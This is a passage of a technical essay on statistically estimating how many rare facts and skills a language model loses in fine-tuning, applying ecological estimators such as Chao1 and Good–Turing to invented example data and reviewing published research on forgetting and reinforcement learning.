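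The definition of an item is a problem here too. The researchers define a fragment by its effect on the model's behavior but match fragments across runs by the words they share. Two differently worded instructions with the same effect can therefore count as two fragments and add false singletons. The researchers also measured each fragment's effect only once before choosing which ones to combine, so some apparent improvements may be due to chance.

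An evaluator interested in skills can avoid part of this problem by counting tasks from a fixed collection, because each task stays the same however the model words its answer. But a single lost skill may then appear as hundreds of failures, or as none if no task in the collection requires it.

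## Estimating the unsampled losses from tests before and after fine-tuning

The frequency counts describe what the original model had. To estimate what fine-tuning removed, an evaluator also needs evidence about the tuned model. The evaluator can draw a second sample from the tuned model with the same prompt, or test the tuned model directly on every item in the first sample, for instance by naming a theorem and asking for its statement. Suppose the tuned model fails this direct test on 150 of the 2,000 items in the invented sample.

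| Times seen in 10,000 draws | Items | Lost items | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 600 | 90 | 15.0% |
| Twice | 240 | 24 | 10.0% |
| Three times | 130 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Four times | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Five times or more | 950 | 21 | 2.2% |
| All | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% |

The unknown losses, beyond these 150, are among the items that the 10,000 draws missed. An evaluator might estimate them by subtracting one model's estimated richness from the other's, by estimating how many items the two models share, by applying the 7.5% loss rate to the unseen items, or by running the estimators on the lost items alone. Only the last method gives an upper limit on the frequency of the unsampled losses and a lower limit on their number.

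### Subtracting one total from another

The simplest method, subtracting the tuned model's Chao1 richness estimate from the original model's, measures only the net loss, because fine-tuning also adds items. If the tuned model has lost 500 rare theorems and learned 500 others, the two totals are equal and the estimated loss is zero. Average benchmark scores have the same defect, as Zhang and Fan's experiment showed.

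Even if fine-tuning added nothing, subtracting one Chao1 estimate from the other would not measure the loss, because Chao1 estimates only a minimum. Suppose it gives at least 2,750 items for the original model and at least 2,600 for the tuned one. The difference of 150 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the loss. The true totals could be 2,750 and 2,749, a loss of 1, or 50,000 and 2,600, a loss of 47,400. If each estimate also has a standard error of 78, as in the invented sample, their difference has a standard error of about 110, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 150.

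Fine-tuning can also change how much a model includes in its answers without being asked. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting across many kinds of capability, measured how much models' answers cover before and after instruction fine-tuning for legal work. Coverage fell by 0.9% for Qwen models, 14.1% for Llama models and 18.5% for Gemma models. A model that gives narrower answers will probably name fewer rare theorems, which lowers its estimated richness even if it can still state every theorem on request.

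### Items that both models have

If the evaluator knew how many items the two models share, gains would no longer interfere, because the number lost is the original model's total minus the shared items. Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the species in two areas. Anne Chao and colleagues published an estimator of shared species in 2000, and Pan, Chao and Foissner published a lower bound in 2009 that has proved more useful in practice.

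Estimating shared items is harder than estimating one total because the unseen ones fall into three groups. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026), in *Saved in translation?*, provide examples of all three from medieval tales of chivalry that existed in both French and Dutch:

- Some tales survive in Dutch but no longer in French. The Dutch *Karel ende Elegast* had a close French counterpart about a hero called Basin, which scholars know only from references in other works.
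- Others survive in French but no longer in Dutch. An inventory of 1417 lists a Dutch book about the Knight of the Lion, apparently a translation of a French romance that still exists.
- A few have disappeared in both languages. A German poem about a foundling states that its source was Flemish, and the lost Flemish text may itself have come from a lost French one.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, derive an estimated minimum for each group. For shared tales that survive only in French, the minimum is a1²/(2 × a2), apart from a factor close to 1, where a1 and a2 count the tales known in both languages that have exactly one and exactly two Dutch manuscripts. Exchanging the languages gives the minimum for tales that survive only in Dutch. For tales lost in both, the minimum is b1²/(4 × b2), where b1 counts the tales with one manuscript in each language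 and b2 those with two in each. Because b2 is often very small, *A statistical toolbox for metagenomics*, which compares the protein families of microbial communities, uses a variant of the last formula that doesn't divide by b2.

The proof is almost the same as for Chao1. In the first two cases, the only change is that each item's terms are multiplied by its chance of appearing in the other sample. This factor is the same whether the item appears never, once or twice in the sample at hand, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still applies. In effect, Chao and Colwell run Chao1 on a subset of the items, chosen by evidence from outside the sample. We can run Chao1 on lost items in the same way.

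Scholars can identify 38 stories shared by French and Dutch, and the estimated minimum is about 57, with a 95% interval from 45 to 165. Most of the missing ones are Dutch versions of stories that survive in French. Kestemont and colleagues found less evidence of stories that vanished from both languages, because a translated story had two chances to survive.

Using the minimum number of shared items to estimate losses from fine-tuning has the same problem as before. The evaluator would subtract it from the minimum number of original items, and the difference between two minimums is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the losses. Also, an item missing from the tuned model's sample may have been lost or may just not have come up yet.

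Some newer statistical models settle this ambiguity by assumption. Colombi, Argiento and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas*, predict how many new species, shared or not, further sampling of two areas would find, and apply their method to ants in two parks in Trieste. Their model assumes that both areas have the same species and differ only in how frequent each one is, so with unlimited sampling every species would turn up in both parks. Applied to an original and a tuned model, this assumption rules out loss regardless of the data, because an item that the tuned model no longer has would count as one it has not named yet.

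Stolf, Rigon and Dunson (2026), in *Bayesian inference on beta diversity via feature allocation models*, distinguish a species' absence from a failure to detect it. They model the chance of recording a species in a sample as the probability that it is present multiplied by the probability that the survey detects it when present. They can estimate only the product from the data, because the same records of airborne fungi could come from species that are often absent but always detected when present, or from species that are always present but usually missed. They therefore repeat the analysis under different assumptions about how the product divides between the two probabilities.

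An evaluator can test the tuned model directly on any item whose name is known, whereas ecologists can't check a park for a particular ant this way. Direct tests remove most of the ambiguity about the 2,000 sampled items, and only the items missing from the original model's sample remain uncertain.

### Borrowing the loss rate of known items

In the direct test, fine-tuning removed 7.5% of the sampled items. If it removed the same share of the unseen items, which Chao1 estimates at 750 or more, it removed at least about 56 of them.

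Biologists make a similar assumption to estimate how many species died out before anyone described them. *A robust nonparametric method for quantifying undetected extinctions* (Chisholm, Giam and colleagues, 2016) uses only the dates of the first and last record of each species. It mainly assumes that undetected species go extinct at the same rate as detected ones. Of the 195 native bird species recorded in Singapore, 58 have disappeared in the last 200 years. The method adds about 9.6 species that disappeared unrecorded, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 19.8. This raises the estimated share of species lost from 29.7% to 33.0%.

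The assumption fails if rare species are both harder to find and more likely to die out. Lum, Tedesco and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the relative performance of two undetected-extinction models*, simulated communities in which less abundant species were more likely to go extinct. They tested Chisholm and colleagues' method and an earlier one that assumes constant rates of discovery and extinction. When common species were also easier to detect, the two methods underestimated the number of undetected extinctions by up to 88.7%. When detection didn't depend on abundance, Chisholm and colleagues' method was only 3.1% too high on average, but the earlier one was still 62.3% too low.

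A sample from a language model always favors items that the model produces more often, which is the property that caused the large errors. Whether fine-tuning also removes rare items more readily is an empirical question, but in the invented data it does. Almost half of the sampled items appeared at least five times, and only 2.2% of those are lost, which lowers the average loss rate to 7.5%. Among singletons, which most closely resemble the unseen items, the loss rate is 15%.

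Data on real species also give reason for caution about using a single rate. Lum and colleagues checked eight sets of records, including Australian birds and North American bivalves, and in three of them species discovered later were more likely to be extinct. *Undescribed species have higher extinction risk than known species* found that, among 53,808 vertebrate species, those described more recently are more often threatened. Turton-Hughes, Holmes and Hassall (2024), in *The diversity of ignorance and the ignorance of diversity*, point out that models of undetected extinction work best for groups with good records. One model requires that discoveries in the group have already levelled off, which excludes groups such as fungi.

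Loss rates can also differ by subject. *CapTrack* reports that instruction fine-tuning lowered Llama models' scores for robustness across languages by up to 29.4% but left Gemma models' scores largely unchanged. An average loss rate from mostly English items would be a poor estimate for unsampled items in other languages.

An evaluator can improve the estimate by letting the predicted loss depend on the kind of item and on how thoroughly people have searched for it. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, related the number of extinct birds known from fossils on 69 island groups to the islands' environment and to the amount of research done there. They then calculated how many extinctions each group would show if researchers had studied it as closely as New Zealand, whose record they treated as complete.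 They estimate about 1,430 bird extinctions since the Late Pleistocene, of which 55% are undiscovered. An evaluator could test one field of knowledge exhaustively and use it to calibrate the others. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely that field resembles the rest, and the estimate would still have no guaranteed bounds.

### Running the estimators on the lost items alone

The remaining method needs no assumption about how the loss rate varies. The evaluator samples the original model, tests each sampled item on the tuned model, discards the items that pass, and applies the estimators to the frequency counts of those that fail. In the invented data, 90 of the failing items were seen once, 24 twice, 10 three times and 5 four times.

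This works because the draws from the original model don't affect which items are lost. The lost items are all those that the original model had and the tuned model would fail, whether or not they are in the sample. This set is fixed once fine-tuning is over and the test is settled, even though the evaluator doesn't know all its members.

The Good–Turing derivation therefore applies unchanged, except that both of its sums run over the lost items only. It gives an estimate of the *unseen lost mass*, the combined probability of the lost items that the sample missed:

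unseen lost mass ≈ lost singletons / n.

For the invented data this is 90/10,000, so one more draw from the original model would have about a 0.9% chance of producing an item that is missing from the sample and that the tuned model has lost.

The estimate of 0.9% is the total missing mass of 6% multiplied by the singletons' loss rate of 15%. One can therefore apply a measured loss rate to the missing mass, provided the rate comes from the singletons. The average rate of 7.5% would give 0.45%, half as much.

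The estimate depends only on the singletons, so the evaluator needs to test just those 600 items. If testing all of them is impractical, a random sample is enough. For example, 30 failures among 200 randomly chosen singletons would also give an estimated loss rate of 15%, though with more uncertainty.

Counting every draw of a lost item, including repeats, also gives an estimate of the total loss. There were at least 90 + 48 + 30 + 20 + 105 = 293 such draws, where 105 is a minimum because the 21 most frequent lost items each appeared at least five times. Lost items therefore made up about 3% or more of the original model's draws. This share is an unbiased estimate of the combined frequency of all lost items, so it already includes the unseen ones. The number of lost singletons then shows how much of that frequency belongs to items nobody has identified.

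### An upper limit on the frequency

The guaranteed error bound for Good–Turing also applies to lost items. The evaluator can replace every retained item in the sample with a single symbol, R. The 10,000 draws are still independent draws from one distribution, now over the lost items and R. R appears thousands of times, so it is neither unseen nor a singleton. The missing mass is therefore the unseen lost mass, and the only singletons are the 90 lost ones.

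Kalai and colleagues use the same method in their proof about made-up facts, where they merge all "I don't know" answers into one. They also cover the case where the merged answer appears only once or not at all. It can then add at most one singleton, and if it never appears, its probability is very likely to be small.

With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound from the earlier section on prediction allows an error of 5.1 percentage points. The unsampled lost items therefore made up at most about 6.0% of the original model's draws. The limit for all unseen items was 11.1%, so testing the singletons nearly halves it. Even if the tuned model had passed every test, the limit would still be 5.1%.

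The evaluator can get a tighter guarantee because the lost items are a small part of the whole. Before looking at any results, the evaluator can divide the draws at random into two halves of 5,000, then count the draws in the second half that name a lost item absent from the first. Given the first half, each draw in the second has the same unknown chance of being counted, equal to the unseen lost mass after 5,000 draws. The count therefore behaves like the number of heads in 5,000 tosses of a biased coin, which has a simple confidence limit.

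In the invented data, this count would be around 64. A singleton falls in the second half with probability 1/2, both appearances of an item seen twice do so with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected count is therefore 90/2 + 2 × 24/4 + 3 × 10/8 + 4 × 5/16, or 62, plus at most about three from the more frequent items. With 64 such draws out of 5,000, the upper 95% limit is about 1.6%. This limit also holds for the full sample of 10,000, because further draws can only reduce the unseen mass.

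If each item's number of appearances is independent of the others', the approximate standard error from the earlier section is √(90 + 2 × 24)/10,000, or 0.12 percentage points. This suggests a range from about 0.7% to 1.1%. The evaluator can use this narrower range as a working estimate and the 1.6% where a guarantee matters.

### A lower limit on the number

Chao1 gave no minimum for the losses when applied to all items. Applied to the lost items alone, it does:

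unseen lost items ≥ 90² / (2 × 24) = 168.75, or about 169.

The inequality holds within this subset, as it did for shared species. Adding the estimated minimum of about 169 unseen losses to the 150 known ones suggests that fine-tuning removed at least 319 or so items. The average loss rate gave only 56 unseen losses, and multiplying the singletons' loss rate of 15% by 750 gives 113. Both figures are lower because loss rates for sampled items don't account for the lost items being rarer as a group. The ratio of singletons to items seen twice is 3.75 among the lost items and 2.5 in the whole sample, which implies that proportionally more of the lost items went unseen.

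As a check, Chao1 can also be applied to the retained items. With 510 singletons and 216 items seen twice, it gives at least 602 unseen retained items. This equals the shared-species minimum for items missing from the original model's sample when the test detects every shared item in the tuned model. Adding the 169 unseen lost items gives 771, slightly more than the 750 from the combined counts, as expected when the ratio of f1 to f2 differs between groups. The true share of unseen items that fine-tuning removed could be higher or lower than 22% (169/771), because both numbers are minimums.

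The smaller counts make this estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 50, so an evaluator who wants 95% confidence can claim only that at least about 87 losses went unseen. With few lost items, f2 could be zero. The variant of Chao1 that Spangher and colleagues used would still work in that case, and it gives 160 here. However, according to *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, its derivation assumes that all species are equally frequent, which is seldom true of real species.

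As with any unseen items, we can still put an upper limit on the number of unsampled losses only for those above a chosen frequency. If the unseen lost mass is at most 1.6%, then at most 16,000 unsampled lost items had a frequency of at least one per million draws. Without the tests on the tuned model, the limit was 111,000.

If each answer lists several items, the whole answer should again count as one draw. Chao and Colwell give formulas for this kind of data, with traps or plots of land in place of answers. Their minimum is (T − 1)/T × f1²/(2 × f2), where T is the number of answers and f1 and f2 are the numbers of items found in exactly one and exactly two answers. As with Good–Toulmin, dependence among the items in an answer can increase the error but doesn't invalidate the inequality.

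### Checking the estimate with more draws

The developer of a language model usually keeps the original weights and can sample the original model again after fine-tuning. This makes predictions about unsampled losses unusually easy to check.

For the lost items in the invented data, the first three terms of the Good–Toulmin series give 90 − 24 + 10 = 76, and subtracting the fourth term, 5, gives 71. If the later counts keep falling, another 10,000 draws from the original model should therefore reveal between 71 and 76 further items that the tuned model fails. Eriksson's formula gives a standard error of about 15, so the evaluator could expect anywhere from about 44 to 103 such items. A result far outside this range would mean something is wrong, such as different settings in the second set of draws or less strict grading by the tester.

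A successful check would support the prediction only over a similar range. The fresh draws would include few of the rarest lost items, so they could not confirm the total number of losses. They could still raise the minimum, because the evaluator would then have counts from 20,000 draws.

### When the sample has influenced the training

The method's main condition is that the sampled items must not have influenced the fine-tuning. The derivation treats the set of lost items as fixed while the draws vary. If developers used the sample to decide what the tuned model should keep, that set depends on the draws, and the lost singletons no longer represent the unseen losses.

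Software developers routinely create this problem with regression tests, which check after each change that everything on a list still works. Suppose the developers put all 2,000 sampled items on the list and adjust the training until the tuned model passes. No singletons are then lost, so the estimated unseen lost mass is zero. But if the adjustments protected only the listed items, the unsampled losses would still make up about 0.9% of the original model's draws. The guaranteed limits would no longer hold either.

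Choosing between versions has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose developers fine-tune 20 versions, each with an unseen lost mass of 0.9%, and release the one that fails on the fewest sampled singletons. If the versions lose different items, chance would make the number of lost singletons vary by about 9 or 10 around 90. The lowest of the 20 would be about 72, so the estimate for the released version would be about 0.72% instead of 0.9%.

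Steering can also make the estimate too high. If developers trained the model to fail on the sampled items, most singletons would be lost even if nearly all the unseen items survived.

Developers can fix this by drawing a fresh sample from the saved original model after they finish training and choose a version to release. In the regression-test example, about 90 of 10,000 fresh draws would be lost items, including most or all of the 71 to 76 distinct items that the Good–Toulmin series predicts. The developers can then add these losses to their tests, but if they retrain the model, they need another fresh sample for the next estimate.

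Measures that protect the model from forgetting generally do not violate the condition. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that training on pretraining data alongside the new task greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model can replace that data. Most of its experiments used small models, with at most 46 million parameters. Generated text may well protect the items it mentions, which will often be the common ones. The estimate remains valid as long as the evaluator's draws are separate from the generated training text, because the lost items are still fixed before the evaluation begins. If the evaluator reused the training text as the sample, the estimate would be too low.

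The derivation also assumes that the test results are correct, but they can be badly wrong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned models appeared to lose common-sense ability because of how the researchers elicited the answers.

### What exists so far

No published study appears to have run these estimators on the items that a language model lost in fine-tuning. The closest work uses the same statistics for other purposes. Li and colleagues estimate how many theorems and diseases different models know but did not produce when sampled, but they do not compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies Good–Turing to a handful of answers to one question to estimate how many different meanings the model might express. Under a simple model of how common the meanings are, a sample of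 ten answers can be expected to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

Published before-and-after comparisons mostly can't supply the missing figures. A benchmark normally includes each question once, so if questions are the items, every lost item is a singleton and f2 is zero. Zhang and Fan's 50 losses among 1,359 questions suggest that about 3.7% of further questions from the same source would change from right to wrong, before any correction for lucky guesses. This is the ordinary loss rate on the benchmark, and it can't be used to estimate how many distinct facts or skills are behind those failures, because the data contain no repeated sightings.

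To obtain the repeats, a researcher could classify the questions by the fact or skill they require, or sample the original model as Li and colleagues did. With an open model and a fine-tuned version of it, most of the work would be the same as theirs. The researcher would also need to test the tuned model on the items seen once or twice, which takes 840 tests in the invented example.

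## Deciding whether an item is lost, and whether rare items go first

Estimates based only on the lost items depend on the accuracy of the test that decides which items are lost. Wrongly counting a singleton as lost raises the estimate as much as a real loss does. This happens when the model passed by a lucky guess before fine-tuning, when its recall is unreliable, when the grading is too strict, or when it answers in an unexpected format. Even when the tuned model really does fail an item, it may still store the knowledge.

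### Losses by type of training

Harmon and colleagues tested about 30 pairs of models, before and after a further round of training, on 12 public benchmarks. They counted a question as forgotten if the answer went from right to wrong, and as gained if it went from wrong to right. They then subtracted the changes that guessing alone would cause.

For this they used the guessing formula introduced earlier, in which a and b are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options:

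flips from guessing = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

corrected forgetting = observed flips − flips from guessing, or zero if this is negative.

The first factor is the share of questions that the original model got right by luck. Subtracting this share from a gives the share the model knew, (ka − 1)/(k − 1), which is the most it could forget.

| Training | Questions forgotten | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|
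| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics (one model) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

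The loss rate among known items is higher than the share of all questions forgotten. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B forget the answers to 10.8% of all questions, but it had known only an estimated 54.5%, so it forgot about one in five of those it had known. This loss rate was about 32% for questions on sports and films, and 13% for science and technology. Within a model family, larger models usually forgot less.

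Some of the highest forgetting figures partly reflect how the models answered. Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, which appears to have forgotten 21.4%, often ignored the required format and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Some models trained on code gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Models further pretrained on code seemed to forget a great deal when given only the question, but much less when the prompt included worked examples.

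INTELLECT-2 showed the least forgetting, 1.3%, and also gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed it. If so, even a nearly unchanged model can show more than 1% forgetting after the correction.

### What the guessing correction leaves out

To illustrate the correction, Harmon and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. They put uncorrected forgetting at 10% and corrected forgetting at about 6%, but their formula gives 8%. Lucky answers make up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the total. Multiplying that by the 30% of answers that are wrong afterwards gives 2%, and subtracting this from 10% leaves 8%.

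More seriously, the formula applies the same chance of a wrong answer to every question. A model that guessed at a question before training will often guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time, not 30%.

Even with the formula, guessing can look like forgetting when the model has not changed. Suppose the same model takes a four-choice test twice and scores 80% both times. It guesses at 26.7% of the questions, made up of the 20% it gets wrong and the 6.7% it gets right by luck. Each guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all answers go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 0.067 × 0.2, or 1.3%, so the other 3.7% looks like forgetting.

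If the tuned model still has to guess wherever the original did, and makes a fresh guess each time, the expected share of such flips is (1 − a)/k. For Zhang and Fan's experiment on teaching computer science in Chinese, this predicts 99 lost answers from guessing alone, about twice the 50 they observed. Their tuned model must have repeated many of the original's guesses. The two accuracies therefore don't determine what share of answers flip through guessing. It could be anywhere from zero, if the tuned model repeats every guess, to (1 − a)/k, if it makes a fresh guess each time.

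### False losses on the invented data

Answers to open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a model may recall an answer on some attempts and not on others. If the original and tuned models each get an item right half the time, comparing one attempt from each will make the item look lost in a quarter of cases, because the original passes with probability 1/2 and the tuned model then fails with probability 1/2. If the evaluator instead assumes, without testing, that the original model can state every theorem it named in a list, such an item will look lost in half of cases.

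Grading errors have a similar effect. Suppose fine-tuning removed nothing from the invented original model, but the test wrongly fails 5% of items. Of the 600 singletons, 30 will look lost, and so will 12 of the 240 items seen twice. The estimators then give

unseen lost mass ≈ 30/10,000 = 0.3%

unseen lost items ≥ 30²/(2 × 12) = 37.5.

The evaluator would report about 38 unseen losses when there were none. A constant error rate shrinks f1 and f2 in the same proportion, so the false minimum is 5% of the 750 unseen items that Chao1 gives for the whole sample.

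Common items provide a partial check on the test's error rate. In the invented test results, the tuned model failed on 21 of the 950 items seen five times or more. A test that wrongly failed 5% of items would have failed about 48, so the error rate for common items can't be much above 2%. The rate could be higher for singletons, because a grader is less likely to recognize a correct statement of an obscure theorem.

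False failures can only enlarge the set of apparently lost items, so the guaranteed upper limit of 1.6% on the unseen lost mass still covers the real losses. But the estimated minimum of 169 unseen losses may be too high, since some of those items may not be lost. If lenient grading produces false passes that hide some losses, the upper limit no longer covers them, but the minimum remains valid because it counts only some of the lost items.

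### Repeated tries and a retest of the original

The simplest remedy is to retest the tuned model on the items it failed. If an item counts as lost only after five failures in a row, an item the model gets right half the time looks lost in about 3% of cases instead of 50%. Only items that failed the first try need more attempts, which in the invented data means 114 of the items seen once or twice.

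On multiple-choice questions, more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses among four options gets at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time. Requiring at least six right answers out of ten cuts that to about 2%, but a model that recalls the answer on only a third of its attempts will then usually fail too. The number of attempts and the pass mark therefore help define a lost item, so the evaluator should set both before looking at the results.

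A second remedy is to give the original model the same test. Items that it also fails can't be losses, because it couldn't do them under that test before fine-tuning. The evaluator can also test the original model twice and count the items it passes the first time and fails the second. If this happens with 30 singletons and the tuned model fails 90, a rough estimate of the real losses among singletons is 60, and the unseen lost mass falls from 0.9% to 0.6%. But the subtraction measures a net change, so if fine-tuning made the model more reliable on some items, those gains would again hide losses on others.

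Neither remedy helps when fine-tuning has changed the format of the model's answers. A tuned model that always puts its answer inside a program will fail every attempt at a test that requires a letter, while the original model passes. The evaluator can find such cases by reading a random sample of the failures and repeating the test with worked examples of the required format.

### Erased or only out of reach

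In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens inside a model when it stops producing something it had learned. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar. In one version, each symbol had six possible expansions, and they then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three. The share of the omitted expansions in the models' output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero.

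The models' internal representations changed much more slowly. For a long time, the models still represented a discarded expansion as equivalent to the three that remained in use. They almost never wrote a discarded expansion themselves, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still use it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. A test of writing would therefore have given a different list of losses than a test of reading for the same model.

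Luo and colleagues attribute the later decline to random variation in the training updates, which slowly accumulates in the weights. The time until the models stopped using an expansion was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The time until the representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. The researchers found a similar delay in a model they pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

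A pretrained language model can also lose access to facts that it still stores. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts while tracking its recall of older facts that it had previously recalled correctly. When the new facts concerned invented people, recall of the old facts fell, recovered and then slowly eroded. When the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered, but they found that most of those old facts were still in the weights. Continued failure during training therefore does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

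Later training overwrites some of what a model has learned. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured how showing OLMo 2 a single copy of a document during training affected its predictions of that document. By the end of training, only 21% of the peak effect survived for the earliest documents, compared with 82% for the latest. Early and late documents were about equally detectable at that point, so the early ones must have left stronger traces at first, and a test run only at the end would have missed the forgetting. These traces are small changes in how well the model predicts a document, so they do not show how many facts it could still state.

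Rare facts may be especially likely to fail a test while the model still stores them. According to Badhe and colleagues, retrieving them can require a very specific prompt that closely resembles the training text where they first appeared. They also report that training on human feedback can push a model towards a generic style that leaves out rare details. If so, a short, general question will produce more false failures among singletons than among common items, and the evaluator will overestimate how many rare facts fine-tuning erased.

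### Whether rare items go first

Studies of forgetting usually measure rarity by how often a fact appears in the training data or how well the model predicts a text. These measures differ from how rarely a model names an item in its lists or how few users' requests call for it, so the studies give only indirect evidence on whether singletons are more easily lost than common items.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) took an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B and trained it further on chemistry texts. Before and after this further training, they measured how well the model predicted the answers in 50,000 examples from its instruction training. The more familiar an example had been to the model before any instruction tuning, the less of it the model forgot. Among examples the model had predicted equally well just before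 the chemistry training, forgetting was about a quarter as large for the familiar ones as for the unfamiliar ones.

Feng and colleagues used smaller models to test whether early familiarity causes this difference. They mixed texts about music into the pretraining data, then trained the models on music until performance stopped improving, and finally trained them on chemistry. The early exposure hardly affected how well the models predicted music texts before the chemistry training, but it reduced how much they forgot afterwards. Two items on which a model does equally well can therefore differ in how easily fine-tuning removes them, and a test before fine-tuning would not show the difference. However, these experiments measured how well the models predicted whole texts, not how well they recalled rare facts.

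Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, one group of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about chosen people. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both common and rare biographies. When the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, its accuracy was about 20 points higher for common biographies than for rare ones.

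OLMo-7B showed the same pattern with real facts, such as capital cities and book authors. It forgot infrequent facts faster and more completely than facts that were at least 100 times as common in its training data. But Krishnan and colleagues were trying to remove these facts, and ordinary fine-tuning may affect untargeted facts differently. The outcome also depended on the training method. When they taught the small model to reply "I don't know", it could still complete both common and rare biographies with more than 98% accuracy.

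The fine-tuning data, as well as an item's frequency, affect which items a model loses. In Palit and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, which facts the model temporarily lost depended on whether their answers resembled those in the new data. A common fact can therefore disappear before a rare one if the fine-tuning data interfere with the common one.

A popular protection against forgetting may also work better for common items. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters while mixing in some of the original pretraining data. They concluded that a share of 1% was enough to prevent forgetting, which they measured as the rise in the model's average prediction error on pretraining text. Their formula for the rise is

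A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and p the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each subject. With p = 1%, the published constants imply that the first term falls by about half for fine-tuning on Wikipedia and by 96% for fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

The average error over ordinary text can barely rise even when a model loses many rare facts. Suppose a model forgets 1,000 facts, each needed for one token in every 10 million, and each loss adds 10 units to the prediction error on that token. The average error then rises by only 0.001 units. For comparison, the constant E in the formula is about 0.05 for most subjects.

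The mixed-in text is also unlikely to contain any particular rare fact. If fine-tuning uses 100 million tokens, 1% is a million tokens, so a fact that appears once in 10 million tokens of pretraining text has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The mixture might still protect facts it doesn't contain, for example by preventing the kind of shared shift that Palit and colleagues observed. The average error can't show whether it protects rare facts as well as common ones.

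In the invented data, the loss rate is much higher for singletons than for common items. An evaluator who saw such a pattern would have to rule out a higher rate of false failures among rare items before concluding that they are more fragile.

### Solutions that disappear in reinforcement learning

Some of the clearest evidence about rare successes comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training raises the probability of attempts like the ones that succeeded. To see what a model can still solve, researchers give it k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one is correct.

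Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version when each had 128 attempts. As training continued, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

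With so many attempts, some right answers could be luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. Programming problems provide another check because a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of software tests. Given more attempts, the original models caught up with the tuned ones on these problems too.

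The total number of solved problems can hide losses, as average accuracy does. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem.

| Tuned model | Solved by both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
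| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Chance produces some apparent losses even with thousands of attempts. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 tries on average, and each gets 8,192 tries, there is a 23% chance that only the original model will solve it. But an apparent gain is equally likely, so chance can't easily explain a large excess of losses. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference between losses and gains would typically be about the square root of their sum. For ProRL, the typical difference would be 15, but the actual difference is 127. The actual difference is 7 for Phi-4, where 6 would be typical, and 21 for OLMo 2, where 14 would be typical, so chance could account for the excess in both.

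The lost problems tend to be ones that the original model rarely solved. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the tuned model, ProRL, solved 28% of the problems on one attempt, and the original model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% and ProRL 30%. A user who asks once is therefore better off with ProRL, even though it solves fewer of the problems when given many attempts.

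*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training does little for the hardest problems because, when none of the sampled attempts is correct, there is no successful solution to reinforce. The paper argues that training on problems in a planned order can take a model beyond what it could originally solve, so the limit is not inherent in reinforcement learning.

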